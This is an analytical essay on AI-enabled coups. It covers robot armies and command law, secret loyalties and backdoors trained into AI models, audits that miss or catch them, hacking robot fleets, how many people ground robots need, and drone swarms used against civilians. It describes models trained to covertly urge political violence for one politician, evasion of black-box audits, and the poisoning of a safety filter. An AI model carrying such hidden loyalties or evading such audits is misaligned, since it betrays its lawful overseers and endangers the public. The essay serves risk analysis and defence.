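In June 2025 President Donald Trump took control of California's National Guard against the governor's wishes and sent troops to Los Angeles during protests over immigration raids. On 12 June a federal judge ruled that this was unlawful. An appeals court suspended the ruling within hours, and a week later it let the president keep command while the case continued.

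If the troops had been robots that obeyed the president throughout that week, he would not have captured them in the sense used here, because the appeals court had left him in lawful command. Their obedience would not have revealed a singular loyalty either, because robots built to obey the law would also have obeyed him.

The difference would appear only if the highest court ruled against the president and he told the robots to carry on. If they did, he would have captured them. But their singular loyalty would date from the day engineers installed it, perhaps under an earlier president who never gave an illegal order. Sahoo and Shenk similarly call a system "exposed" if the government has no independent way to enforce its orders, and captured only once an attempt to enforce one has failed. A country could have an exposed robot force for decades without noticing.

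It is hard to say what the robots should do while the courts are still arguing. If they stop whenever someone challenges an order, anyone with a lawyer can immobilise the army. If they continue, the president keeps whatever he can achieve before the final ruling. Forethought considers three ways for machines to settle unclear cases and finds a danger in each:

- They could follow the intentions of the people who wrote their rules, but this would give those people enormous power.
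- They could predict what a court or committee would decide, but then the court could stage the coup.
- They could interpret the text themselves, but someone might find a loophole.

Davidson suggested in the interview that machines might predict how a supreme court would rule if its judges were acting in good faith. This would help against a corrupt court, although somebody would still have to define good faith.

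Human soldiers can also find it hard to judge whether to obey an order. Under American military law, they must presume an order is lawful unless it is patently illegal. In practice, some obey at once while others stall or ask for the order in writing, and the delay can give courts and politicians time to act. A thousand robots with the same software would all make the same decision at the same moment. A state that automates its army therefore decides in advance, perhaps without realizing it, which side the army will take in a constitutional crisis.

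### Loyalties hidden in the software

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve someone other than its lawful commanders. Forethought worries most about executives of AI companies. An executive could tell the company's AI systems to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models could pass the loyalty to their successors, until one of them helped design the software for military robots. Even careful testing by the army might not catch the loyalty, which would have entered the models years before the army signed a contract.

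Foreign governments could try something similar by placing agents inside a company or planting data that its models learn from. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, list states and insiders among the main threats. One of their examples is an autonomous weapon with a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off by a particular trigger) that makes it avoid targets displaying a certain visual marking. An army officer would find this harder, since officers rarely have access to a model's training.

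In a later essay, *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), Banerjee sets three conditions for a catastrophic secret loyalty. The model must learn the loyalty its trainer intended, conceal it, and be capable and widely deployed enough to act on it. He thinks models already meet the first condition or nearly do. He is least sure about concealment.

Recent experiments support his first point. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained three openly available language models of different sizes to be secretly loyal to one politician. The models encouraged users to commit acts such as political violence or sabotage on his behalf, but only if the user already held extreme views that would benefit him. In new conversations that met these conditions, the loyalty appeared about 70 percent of the time. When the researchers substituted a different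 politician, it appeared at most 1 percent of the time. On ordinary requests, the models behaved almost exactly as they had before the training.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models with five black-box methods, which examine only what a model writes. These included questioning the model directly and writing the start of its answer for it. None of the methods found the loyalty, even when the auditor knew that one existed and what triggered it. Auditors who knew which politician benefited did better, even if they didn't know the trigger. Their best result came from questioning the medium-sized model directly, which exposed the loyalty in 17 percent of attempts.

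Even that rate is useful, because an auditor can ask many times and needs only one clear result. But questioning the model is not dependable. In another model, the researchers diluted the harmful examples to about 3 percent of the training data, and an auditor who knew the politician's name found nothing in 150 attempts. Checking the training data worked better. Another AI model that read samples of the data could pick out harmful conversations, though less precisely when they were more diluted.

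Auditors can do more if they have access to a model's internal activity. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) start with a public model that they assume has no hidden behaviour. They train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. It learns the suspect model's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour, because ordinary prompts do not trigger that. They then run about 5,000 other prompts through both models and look for the ones on which the two differ most.

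They tried this on a model that they had trained to quote the villain Voldemort whenever a user gushed about Harry Potter. The difference between the models was about 204 standard deviations above normal on prompts that triggered the quotation, compared with about 4 on similar prompts that did not. The method ranked suspicious prompts well above chance in all eight backdoored models they tested. Its overall ranking was poorest for a model that reacted to a fixed code word, a kind of trigger that a careful attacker might well choose. An auditor also needs test prompts that come fairly close to the trigger. The tests used small language models, whereas the software of a combat robot may react to images or radio signals instead of sentences.

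In July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* (2026), xAI said the behaviour was unintended and came from the model's knowledge of who had made it. The case shows that a deployed model can defer to one person without its users being told, though it is not evidence of a plot.

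Davidson gives several reasons why an executive might fail. Copies of a disloyal model could survive for years, until someone invents a test that exposes it. Armies will also probably use hundreds of specialised AI systems to run different equipment, and a loyalty in one general model would have to spread to many of them. Military reviewers, who already worry about Chinese spies in AI companies, would be looking for hidden loyalties. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, added that an executive who can hide a loyalty from everyone else should fear that the AI is hiding one from him. Davidson was not persuaded, because the executive could hold back some tests and never train the model to pass them.

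Auditors looking for a secret loyalty also have less to search than they would with an AI that had developed strange goals by accident, because someone has to benefit from the loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (2026), a conference paper, argues that this gives defenders a starting point. Banerjee counts about 25 people who deserve the closest attention, or between 500 and 2,000 including every insider with access to training systems. He also expects an attacker to need an AI research assistant to do the work, so a company could search its chat logs for the attacker's instructions.

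These defences should work quite well against a spy or a junior engineer, but they are much weaker against a chief executive who can decide who reads the logs and what the auditors see. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* warns that an attacker inside the training process could also corrupt the monitoring software. It cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety filter.

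### Hacking robots already in service

Someone could seize a robot force by hacking it, even if its owners had built it properly. In 2018 the US Government Accountability Office reported that test teams using fairly simple tools had taken control of American weapon systems largely unnoticed. Stealing a few robots would not be enough for a coup. Forethought thinks an attacker would need a large lead in hacking over everyone else, and the target army would need to have already deployed fully autonomous systems widely.

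A foreign intelligence service, an AI company or a few officials with exclusive access to the best tools might acquire such a lead. In Forethought's scenario, the legislature opposes the president, so he hacks his own army's robots, disables some and uses the others to impose martial law. A foreign government would probably find it easier to paralyse a robot force than to govern a country with one, because governing would still require local allies to give the orders.

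Taking over a fleet this way is difficult because the attacker has to capture thousands of machines almost at once, before their commanders notice and cut the links. Defenders can use the same AI tools to find flaws in their own software, and they can start earlier because they have the code. Forethought responds that a small group might keep the best tools to itself, and that AI-designed weapons may share so much software that a few flaws would give an attacker access to most of them. Defenders probably have the advantage if they get the strongest tools first, but not if the attacker controls those tools, as in the scenario.

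### A private robot army

Someone who cannot take over the state's robots might build their own. Raising an army has always been slow and hard to hide because it takes many people, any of whom might talk. Forethought suggests that advanced AI could design weapons in months and run the factories that make them, so few people, if any, would need to know about the project. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds that even a group outside the state might build an automated military from scratch.

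Money might not be much of an obstacle. At $500 each, the price of a cheap Ukrainian attack drone, 100,000 drones would cost $50 million. But drones also need warheads, batteries, storage and test flights. Suppliers, lorry drivers and neighbours can report what they see, even if the factory has no workers. This is a serious objection to any plan that depends on hiding an army, but a weaker one to secrecy in the design stage. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a study of how companies use AI models internally, argues that governments have little oversight of such use and that this makes secrecy and speed possible.

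The robots' purpose would be easier to hide than the robots themselves. A head of state or a senior officer could order a robot guard through the normal procurement system and say it was for protecting ministries. An AI company could own factories full of general-purpose robots for commercial reasons and convert them later. In Forethought's scenario for this route, the government tries to break up a giant AI company, and the company's chief executive has its robots manufacture an army of tiny drones. The scenario assumes that the company has already automated most kinds of work and raised trillions of dollars. A head of state would need far less new technology, since rulers have built personal guards for centuries.

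### How much of a force is enough

These people may not need to control every robot. Forethought points out that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. In Niger in 2023, for example, the presidential guard staged a coup, and within a day the army's command announced its support, saying it wanted to avoid bloodshed.

A revolt can fail even when the rest of the army stays out of it. In June 2023 Yevgeny Prigozhin sent thousands of his Wagner mercenaries towards Moscow. Most Russian units did little to stop them, but hardly any joined, and he turned back the same day without having captured the capital or the president.

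Officers may stand aside in a crisis because they expect the plotter to win, but what uncaptured robots do depends on their settings and on whoever can still give them orders. In the interview, Davidson gave an example in which only 10 percent of the robots are loyal to the plotter, but that is enough because the other 90 percent are set to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

A simple model shows how much depends on that setting. Let *c* be the captured share of a fleet and *i* the share that stays idle. The remaining share, 1 − *c* − *i*, resists. If all the robots are equally good and nobody else takes part, the captured ones outnumber the resisters when

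*c* > (1 − *i*) / 2.

If no robots stay idle, the plotter needs more than half the fleet. If half stay idle, he needs more than a quarter, and if 80 percent do, more than a tenth. Numbers alone would not decide a fight between captured and loyal robots, as a later section discusses, and human troops could change the result completely. But in this model, the claim about a few battalions applies to robots only if most of the others stay idle.

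Robots that stop when the chain of command is in doubt are harder for a usurper to use, but they also will not oppose a small group of robots that the usurper has captured. Designers could instead program robots to attack rebels, but a plotter may then try to make them identify the loyal side as the rebels.

A third possibility is to let human officers decide what the uncaptured robots do. The plotter then has to influence what the officers believe about one another, as in an ordinary coup, but with fewer people to convince. He might also have a new alternative to seizing the radio station. In another of Forethought's scenarios, plotters hack an AI adviser that most officers rely on and use it to tell them all at once that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded.

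### One software supplier or four

The more robots share the same software, the more of them an attacker can capture through a single flaw or hidden loyalty in it. If a fleet of 10,000 robots all run one supplier's software, and an attacker has a hypothetical 10 percent chance of taking control of that software, the attacker has a 10 percent chance of capturing the whole fleet and a 90 percent chance of capturing none of it.

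If four suppliers each provide a quarter of the fleet, and each has the same 10 percent risk independent of the others, the attacker still captures 1,000 robots on average (four times 10 percent of 2,500). But the chance of a very large capture falls sharply.

| Share of the fleet captured | One shared software base | Four independent suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| At least a quarter | 10% | 34.4% |
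| At least half | 10% | 5.2% |
| At least three quarters | 10% | 0.37% |
| The whole fleet | 10% | 0.01% |

If four suppliers each build a quarter of the fleet, and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of capturing each supplier's robots, the chance of losing the whole fleet is one in 10,000, compared with one in 10 for a single supplier. But the chance of losing at least a quarter of the fleet rises from 10% to about 34%, because the attacker needs to succeed with only one of the four. If a quarter is enough for a coup, as it would be when most of the other robots stay idle, four suppliers are more dangerous than one. Buying from several suppliers protects a country only if the uncaptured robots, or people, will resist.

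The four suppliers also have to be independent. Suppose they all use the same AI model to write their code, and there is a 2 percent chance that the model has a secret loyalty that it passes on to every robot through that code. The chance of losing the whole fleet then rises from 0.01 percent to about 2 percent. Forethought therefore recommends that armies use AI from several developers as well as robots from several manufacturers.

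Banerjee thinks it is realistic to expect that models from different companies won't share a secret loyalty, because one person is unlikely to penetrate every leading AI company. Those models could then check one another's work. But he also thinks it more likely than not that one company will pull far ahead, leaving no equally capable model from another company to check its models.

Davidson suggests putting two companies' AI systems in each robot, one to control it and the other able to shut it down. If each system has an independent 10 percent chance of being compromised, the chance that an attacker can steer the fleet without interference falls to 1 percent. The chance that he can at least immobilise it rises to 19 percent, because compromising either system is enough. The design is probably worthwhile as protection against a coup by robots, but less so if the country is relying on them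 to stop an invasion.

### How far AI has come since April 2025

The command-structure route needs the least progress in AI. Once robots can do soldiers' work without crews, a leader only has to ensure that they obey him, and Davidson notes that this takes no brilliant strategy. Narrow secret loyalties are already possible, at least in small language models. A broad loyalty, where a model uses its own judgement and passes the loyalty on to later models, requires more advanced AI. A hacker would need much better tools than the defenders have, and building a secret army would need AI that could do most weapons research and factory work.

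AI has moved furthest towards automating its own development. As of December 2026, it writes most of the code at the leading AI companies and does a growing share of their research. Banerjee expects this to be the first ability that makes secret loyalties catastrophic, because a secretly loyal model could train its successors. Banerjee and Aarne judged that models still lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and independence to scheme for someone over long periods. That gap is narrowing as AI agents take on longer tasks with less supervision. Models have also become much better at finding software flaws, but several companies have strong models, so no company seems to have the exclusive lead that Forethought's hacking scenario requires.

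Armies have adopted AI faster in their offices than in their combat robots. According to *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, leading models serve millions of military personnel on classified networks and support the selection of targets. A disloyal model could do harm by giving bad advice, but it could not order a battalion of robots into a parliament building, because no army has a battalion that operates without people. Banerjee likewise expects control of physical machines to come later than the other dangerous abilities.

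Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10 percent, a figure he called "very made up". He reached it by guessing the chances of a few steps, and it covers political manoeuvring as well as robots, so it is better evidence of how seriously he takes the problem than of how likely a coup is. For now, anyone who captured a robot force would also have to win over the crews who drive, repair and arm it.

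## How many people a robot army still needs

A ruler who replaces soldiers with robots still depends on the people who keep the robots running, so the number of those people matters. Published headcounts are rare. In *Your Questions About UGVs, a.k.a Ground Robots*, Korshak, the Kyiv Post's military correspondent, describes a Ukrainian brigade that had "dozens, but not hundreds" of ground robots and a whole battalion to run them. He guesses that the battalion had 200 to 250 people. Taken literally, his figures allow anything from two to ten people per robot. The commander told Korshak that the unit had more robots than people to operate them. It could probably run most of the fleet in a short burst, but not around the clock.

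### The crew behind one robot

Korshak compares sending out a ground robot to launching a fighter jet. Someone tows it towards the front on a trailer, which a security team guards. An operator drives the robot while intelligence staff help him interpret the screens, a mechanic looks after the machine, and a commander coordinates it with aerial drones, artillery and infantry. The driving alone can take hours. The Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* mentions a supply robot that made 18 trips in a month and spent 88.5 hours on the move, or nearly five hours a trip.

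Repairs take more people. According to the Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, Ukrainian brigades put a workshop of ten to twelve people inside each unmanned-systems battalion. The workshop staff diagnose faults, make spare parts and change radio frequencies when Russian jamming changes. Soldiers interviewed in Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* said units also have to modify nearly every robot before using it. They add cameras and satellite terminals. About 200 models are in circulation, so a mechanic who knows one may not know another. Somebody also has to charge the batteries, which take about four hours each, and clear the gun when a round jams.

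Watling (2024), in *Automation Does Not Lead to Leaner Land Forces*, argues that robots change the jobs soldiers do without reducing the number of soldiers an army needs. He imagines a squad of twelve soldiers in three teams, which robots would make much deadlier but not necessarily smaller. Two teams carry out the assault, and a tracked robot cannot replace them because it cannot storm a trench, climb into a building or process prisoners. The third team provides covering fire, which a robot machine gun does better than a human gunner. But someone has to supervise the robot, since Watling has watched such machines keep shooting at dead targets and get stuck at a farm gate. A second soldier has to stay with the supervisor in case he is hurt, and the drone operator, who is looking into goggles, also needs someone nearby.

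Grouping robots together saves some labour. Watling thinks two people could oversee the firing of a whole platoon of robot machine guns. They would still need others to tow broken vehicles, fix the software and take over while they slept. The American Reaper drone also seemed to save labour at first, but by the 2010s up to 150 people could be involved in keeping one on patrol, mostly because analysts had to interpret what it recorded.

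His argument is weaker for supply robots. UNITED24 Media's *How Ukraine builds its ground robots for the kill zone* reports that moving 500 kilograms to a position can take up to ten soldiers, while one robot can carry that load several times in a night. Even so, a Ukrainian commander said in July 2025, "So far, we haven't reduced personnel, we've reduced risk," according to the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's new ground drones are hitting the battlefield in ever-increasing numbers*.

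Moving people to the rear matters politically even if their number stays the same. A rifleman facing a crowd sees the people he has orders to shoot. A mechanic who charges batteries in the morning may not know where the robots will go that night, so he has less reason to refuse.

### Which jobs software is taking over

Engineers have made the most progress in automating the operator's job. Ukrainska Pravda (2026) describes a gun turret that scans its sector, follows anything warm or moving and alerts the operator. Bidochko writes that most supposedly autonomous ground robots follow preset routes or avoid simple obstacles, and that each additional drone still generally needs another operator. Developers are working on navigation without GPS and on robots that continue or return when they lose their link. They also want to automate the choice of communication channel, route planning, loading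 and unloading. Each of these would let one crew handle more missions.

Repair is much further from automation. Workshops use 3D printers to make parts, and the Modern War Institute article suggests that small maintenance robots could help, but people still do the repairs. Programmers may be easier to replace, given how much code AI already writes. Factory work is spread across many small firms. More than 280 Ukrainian companies are developing ground robots, according to the think tank CEPA, and some of their parts come from China.

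This order of automation limits what autonomous weapons alone could do for a ruler. Suppose each robot needs three people, one to operate it and two to move, charge, arm and repair it. Software that replaced every operator would remove everyone who could refuse to fire, but the ruler would still need the other two thirds of the staff.

### Forty-five days at a crossroads

In 2025 the Droid TW 12.7, a tracked Ukrainian robot with a heavy machine gun, defended a road junction for 45 days with no soldiers at the position. Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) places the robot's operator about 10 kilometres away. Aerial drones watched the area, and the operator opened fire when they confirmed a threat.

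The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine’s robot army will be crucial in 2026* reports that a crew serviced and reloaded the robot every 48 hours, or about 22 times in all. Charter97 (2026), relaying an interview with the unit's commander, Mykola Zinkevych, puts the crew about four kilometres from the line of contact. Each service took four hours at first and two after the unit bought more batteries, so the robot was out of action roughly 8 percent of the time at first and 4 percent later.

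Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks* gives a different account, based on an interview the same commander gave to the manufacturer. In this version, the robot drove forward each day and withdrew to a covered place each evening, which would have left the junction without a robot at night. It is hard to settle which version is right because almost everything known about the episode comes from the unit and the manufacturer. In the 48-hour version, the robot would have run out of power or ammunition within days if its crew had walked out.

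### How long ground robots last

Few ground robots survive as long as that one. A company commander in Ukraine's Khartiia Corps said in August 2026 that supply robots near Kupiansk lasted three or four missions, compared with 15 to 20 in other areas, according to the news site NV. Mukhina (2026) reports in *Ukrainian robot commander calls ground robots "Persian elephants"* that the robots had once lasted 12 to 15 missions, before attack drones and mines reduced that number. The commander had so few supply robots that he had converted armed ones to haul supplies.

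Loss rates differ greatly between units. Bidochko cites a manufacturer who said in late 2025 that one brigade was losing two to five ground robots a day. In the brigade Korshak visited, losing even one was a big deal and did not happen every week. Many robots also fail without being destroyed. One officer told the Lowy Institute that in some conditions they failed to reach their destination four times out of five. Frontliner's *Supply shortages and drone threats* describes how soldiers may have to walk several kilometres under threat from drones to free a stuck robot. Zinkevych refuses to risk people this way and sends other robots instead where he can.

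Ten thousand missions use up 2,500 robots if each robot lasts four missions on average, or 500 if each lasts 20. An army that fights a war with robots therefore depends on its factories almost as much as on its crews. A ruler facing unarmed protesters would lose far fewer machines, so he would probably need fewer mechanics and factory workers than Ukraine's losses suggest.

### Whether robots can hold ground

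Holding a place means detecting people who enter it, stopping them, and searching the cellars and upper floors where they might hide. The Droid stopped people at one junction, while aerial drones did most of the detecting. The Atlantic Council article argues that robots cannot do the whole job, because soldiers have to clear the small Russian groups that slip into towns. It cites Valerii Zaluzhnyi, Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, who thinks current technology cannot replace people at scale. According to the Deccan Herald's *The killer robots are changing the battlefields*, most ground robots last about 24 hours before their batteries die or the enemy destroys them. Even after machines clear a trench, soldiers have to move in to hold it, or at least to change their batteries.

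RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026) explains why better software may not solve this quickly. Navigating a battlefield takes a lot of computing power. Putting the computers on the robot makes each machine more expensive, while putting them elsewhere requires a link that the enemy can cut.

Some Ukrainians are more optimistic. Brigadier General Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the 3rd Army Corps, said units that made full use of ground robots could need up to 30 percent fewer frontline infantry by the end of 2026, and perhaps 80 percent fewer eventually, which would still leave a fifth of the infantry in place. The manufacturer NUMO Robotics told CEPA that replacing most frontline soldiers would take 150,000 to 200,000 robots a year, three to four times as many as Ukraine planned to order in 2026. NUMO would profit from such an order, and its estimate doesn't cover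 the people needed to run the machines.

The sceptics have the stronger case for now, at least when the enemy is armed. Robots can keep attackers from taking a junction or a field for weeks, but nobody has shown that they can control a town without soldiers.

### Staff for 10,000 robots

Two guard units give a sense of how many people a ruler can keep loyal. Blaise Compaoré ruled Burkina Faso for 27 years, and a presidential guard of about 1,300 protected him for much of that time. Saddam Hussein's Special Republican Guard, which protected him in Baghdad, had roughly 15,000 men, though estimates vary. Both rulers also had ordinary soldiers and police, so neither guard kept its ruler in power by itself.

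| Assumed staffing | People for 10,000 robots | Compared with Compaoré's guard | Compared with Saddam's guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three per robot | 30,000 | 23 times as many | Twice as many |
| One per robot | 10,000 | Nearly 8 times as many | Two thirds |
| One per fifty robots | 200 | 15 percent | About 1 percent |

All three ratios are assumptions. Three people per robot is near the low end of what Korshak's figures allow. One person per robot is fewer than any Ukrainian unit described here seems to need, because Bidochko's rule of one operator per drone counts only the operators. No source supports one person per fifty robots. Watling's two supervisors for a platoon come closest, but they only watch the guns.

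Because staff work in shifts, each person on duty is responsible for more robots than the lower ratios suggest. If 10,000 people work eight hours a day with no days off, only about 3,300 are on duty at once, and some of those may be doing repairs. With a staff of 200, about 67 are on duty, and each is responsible for 150 robots. The robots would have to drive, choose targets, recharge and rearm themselves, and mostly repair one another.

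### Mass refusal and a few key specialists

A ruler who needs 30,000 people to run his robot army has to keep a large part of society at least willing to work for him. If a tenth of the operators stay at home, about a tenth of the robots stop. A ruler who needs only 200 can choose them individually, pay them well and have them watched. But some of those 200, such as the engineers who maintain the robots' shared software, may be able to stop the whole fleet.

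A striking worker has less power if the ruler can easily replace him. Frontliner profiles a 54-year-old Ukrainian who learned to operate a ground robot in a few days near the front, although full training usually takes months. Defence Leaders reports that training recruits from civilian life takes up to six weeks. A ruler with loyal instructors could therefore replace many of his operators within weeks.

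Even skilled workers can overestimate how hard they are to replace. In 1981 nearly 13,000 American air traffic controllers went on strike. President Ronald Reagan fired more than 11,000 of them and kept a reduced service going with supervisors, military controllers and non-striking staff. The only engineer who understands a fleet's control software is harder to replace, and he can sabotage the fleet from his desk. He might also use his knowledge to take the fleet for himself, so a ruler who depends on a few specialists has some of the same reasons to fear them that he had to fear his guards.

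Some of the key specialists may live abroad. The Transatlantic Dialogue Center's *Ukraine’s ‘Future Force’ Interview Series* (2026) warns that dependence on a single satellite provider makes Ukraine's ground robots vulnerable. A foreign company that can cut the link can also stop a usurper's robots, but it may not care what happens to the people they threaten.

A mechanics' strike also takes time to have an effect. Soldiers can stop a coup by refusing to move, but robots that are already charged and loaded may keep working for a day or two after their mechanics walk out, and a coup can be over by then. Mechanics therefore restrain a ruler who wants to govern by force for years much more than one who needs to seize the capital in an afternoon.

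### Governments that no longer need their citizens

A government also needs civilians to cooperate. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp as German chancellor, while most of the army stayed neutral. Workers answered with a general strike that shut down the city's transport and power, many civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, and the central bank refused to give him money. He gave up after four days, even though his soldiers had obeyed him.

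*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) warns that AI could remove this wider dependence without a coup, and without anyone planning it. It argues that states serve their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI did this work more cheaply, governments and companies would replace people to stay competitive. Tax revenue would then come mainly from AI businesses, and the state would have less reason to educate its citizens, keep them healthy or listen to them. Citizens would also lose influence over the economy and culture, which would make it harder for them to resist.

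The change in revenue could be very large. Personal income and payroll taxes supply more than four fifths of American federal revenue, and most of that comes from people's work.

Oil states offer a partial test, because their governments can live on money that few citizens help to earn. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that, among 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, those that relied more on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Haber and Menaldo disputed this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), which followed countries over much longer periods, some from 1800, and found that growing reliance on oil or minerals did not generally make them more authoritarian. Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the harmful effect appeared only after governments took control of their oil industries in the 1970s. Norway has stayed democratic.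 Oil money may therefore do more to keep existing autocrats in power than to destroy established democracies.

There are other reasons to doubt the argument. Voting rights survived the end of conscription, so institutions can outlive the needs that helped create them. Citizens might own shares in AI companies or use AI advisers to defend their interests. And if AI takes over most jobs but not all, the people in the remaining essential jobs could become more powerful, as a few specialists in a robot force might. On ownership, Kulveit and colleagues reply convincingly that property is worth little if the state will not enforce property rights. Their argument is weaker on timing, because it requires AI to replace people across most of the economy and government, and elected politicians would have many chances to respond before then.

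### Where the restraint gives way

For a robot force, the critical number is how many people the ruler can trust to help him break the law. He needs help from outside that group as long as

robots × staff per robot > trusted people.

A ruler like Saddam, with 15,000 trusted people, could run 10,000 robots without outsiders once each robot needed fewer than 1.5 people, which is not far below the lowest ratio Korshak's figures allow. A ruler like Compaoré, with 1,300 trusted people, could run the same fleet only if each person could handle about eight robots. For an elected president with 200 devoted followers, each person would have to handle fifty. All three could do without outsiders sooner if a smaller fleet were enough. At three people per robot, 1,300 people could already run about 430 robots.

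The restraint weakens gradually at first, as each improvement lets the ruler drop the people he trusts least. It then largely fails once his own circle can do all the work, which happens much earlier for a dictator with a large loyal guard than for a president without one. Even then, the ruler still depends on that circle to some degree. When protesters forced Compaoré out in 2014, his guard's deputy commander took power.

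A state would probably need its citizens as workers and taxpayers for longer than it needs them as soldiers, because AI would have to replace people in thousands of different jobs. If robot forces become nearly self-sufficient while the economy still runs on human labour, a usurper could take the capital with a few hundred helpers and then face a general strike like the one that defeated the Kapp Putsch in Germany in 1920.

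## Using a robot force against a population

A usurper who has taken the capital still has to make millions of people obey him. He could use robots to guard key sites, disperse crowds, kill selected opponents, or kill and terrorise a whole group. These jobs differ greatly in what the robots must be able to do and what he must know.

### What each use requires

Guarding a palace or a television station is probably the easiest job to automate. The robots stay in a small area, close to their chargers and mechanics, and only have to detect and stop people who approach. In the demilitarised zone on its northern border, South Korea uses the SGR-A1, a gun turret that can select its own targets. Kallenborn points out that the army can assume anyone there is hostile. That assumption fails at a city ministry, where staff, couriers and passers-by come near the door all day. The robots would need a list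 of people to let in and a reliable way to recognise them, unless the ruler closed the surrounding streets.

To disperse a crowd, robots need to track where people are, which streets they can leave by and whether they are leaving, but they don't need to identify anyone. The difficult part is using enough force to move people without causing a crush, and stopping once they comply. Explosive drones cannot do this, because they can only threaten or kill. Tear gas is more suitable. In February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana used human-operated drones to drop it on farmers marching towards Delhi.

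Killing selected opponents takes the most information. The ruler must know who they are, what they look like and roughly where to find them, and the software must tell them apart from everyone else. Suppose he wants to kill 1,000 opponents in a city of a million. His drones recognise 99 percent of the opponents they see, but mistake one in a thousand other people for an opponent. If the drones see everyone, they kill 990 opponents and 999 other people. If the secret police have already traced the 1,000 to buildings they share with 4,000 neighbours, the drones can search only those buildings, and they kill 990 opponents and about four neighbours. Such a ruler would depend at least as much on surveillance as on the drones.

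Killing or terrorising a whole group is the most destructive use of the machines and among the least technically demanding. If the group lives apart from others, the owner only needs a map, and the software only has to detect human beings. If the group lives among others, the software needs a visible way to tell its members apart. Kallenborn warns that signs of ethnicity are often physical and that software might learn to detect them, which could make swarms attractive for genocide. Mistakes would matter little to a ruler whose aim was to spread fear.

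### Russell's argument about numbers

In 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, released *Slaughterbots*, a short film in which tiny drones use face recognition to hunt people down. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist behind it, said he wanted to show that autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction "because you can launch as many as you want".

Russell explains in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms* that a small group can use as many autonomous weapons as it can obtain, but only a few remotely controlled ones at once, because each of those needs a pilot. He expects that small numbers of home-made autonomous weapons might raise the death toll of an attack on civilians from tens to hundreds. Large swarms could kill tens of thousands of people and eventually millions.

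Russell was writing about terrorists and other groups outside the state, but his argument fits a ruler at least as well. A ruler has more money, can buy drones openly and may have more reason to avoid pilots, since soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their own people. But someone still has to build, charge and arm the drones. If each drone flies only once, those people finish their work before the attack begins, so they restrain the ruler less than crews who must keep ground robots running day after day.

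### Kallenborn's test

Whether such a swarm is a weapon of mass destruction depends on the definition, and a study that Kallenborn cites found 20 of them in use within the US government alone. He asks instead why people treat nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as a separate class, and finds three reasons:

- **Harm.** They can kill very large numbers of people.
- **Morality.** Their users cannot reliably spare civilians.
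- **Method.** They kill by unusual means, such as disease or radiation, which require special defences.

Kallenborn then applies these reasons to armed, fully autonomous drone swarms, which move and choose targets without human direction. The first applies because the owner can keep adding drones until the swarm passes any threshold of harm. The second applies because, in his judgement in 2020, software could not yet distinguish fighters from civilians well enough. For example, a man with a rifle may be a farmer, and a soldier may be too badly wounded to fight. The third does not apply, because the swarms kill with ordinary bullets and explosives, but he thinks the first two are enough.

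Kallenborn's case on harm is persuasive only together with Russell's argument. An army with enough rifles could also pass any threshold, but it would need a person to fire each one. The moral criterion is less useful for judging domestic misuse. He accepts that better software might one day let a swarm spare civilians, and that the swarm would then no longer qualify. But software that could reliably distinguish one kind of person from another would also help a ruler who wanted to kill only one ethnic group.

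How a weapon is labeled could affect how other countries respond to its use. In a 2012 *Washington Post* poll, 17 percent of Americans supported military involvement in Syria's civil war, but 63 percent supported it if the government used chemical weapons on its people. Drone swarms carry no comparable stigma, so a ruler might expect less foreign interference if he used them instead of gas.

Kallenborn also thinks swarms would make poor strategic deterrents, meaning weapons a state holds to frighten other states out of attacking it. A deterrent has to work reliably, and drones are much easier to stop than nuclear missiles. Defenders can shoot drones down, jam them, catch them in nets or disable their electronics with microwaves. An inventory he cites listed 537 systems for countering aerial drones.

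That objection is weak when a ruler uses drones against his own citizens. A foreign army might still attack if nine drones in ten failed, but a one in ten chance of being killed would keep most people away from a demonstration. The government would also own most of the jammers and anti-aircraft guns.

### How much new technology a massacre would need

Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, argues that building drones to kill civilians indiscriminately would require almost no new technology. Drones can already navigate buildings and follow people, and cheap modules can guide them to a target after the pilot loses contact. Engineers would mainly have to combine these functions in one small machine. He estimates that they could do this for a few thousand dollars, either now or within years.

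He says armies still use pilots because battlefields are much harder for autonomous drones. A drone at the front must recognise its own side's soldiers, ignore decoys and find the weak points of armoured vehicles, abilities that a drone sent to kill anyone it finds does not need.

Choussat's distinction is convincing, but his cost estimate is less reliable. He extrapolates from separate parts and demonstrations rather than from a tested weapon, and the indoor drones he describes typically cost tens of thousands of dollars. He is also writing about terrorists and rogue states threatening foreign cities. A ruler usually wants to govern a city after an attack, and his own officials, police and supporters live there. Indiscriminate drones would be more useful to him against a rebellious region than in his capital.

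### What would limit such an attack

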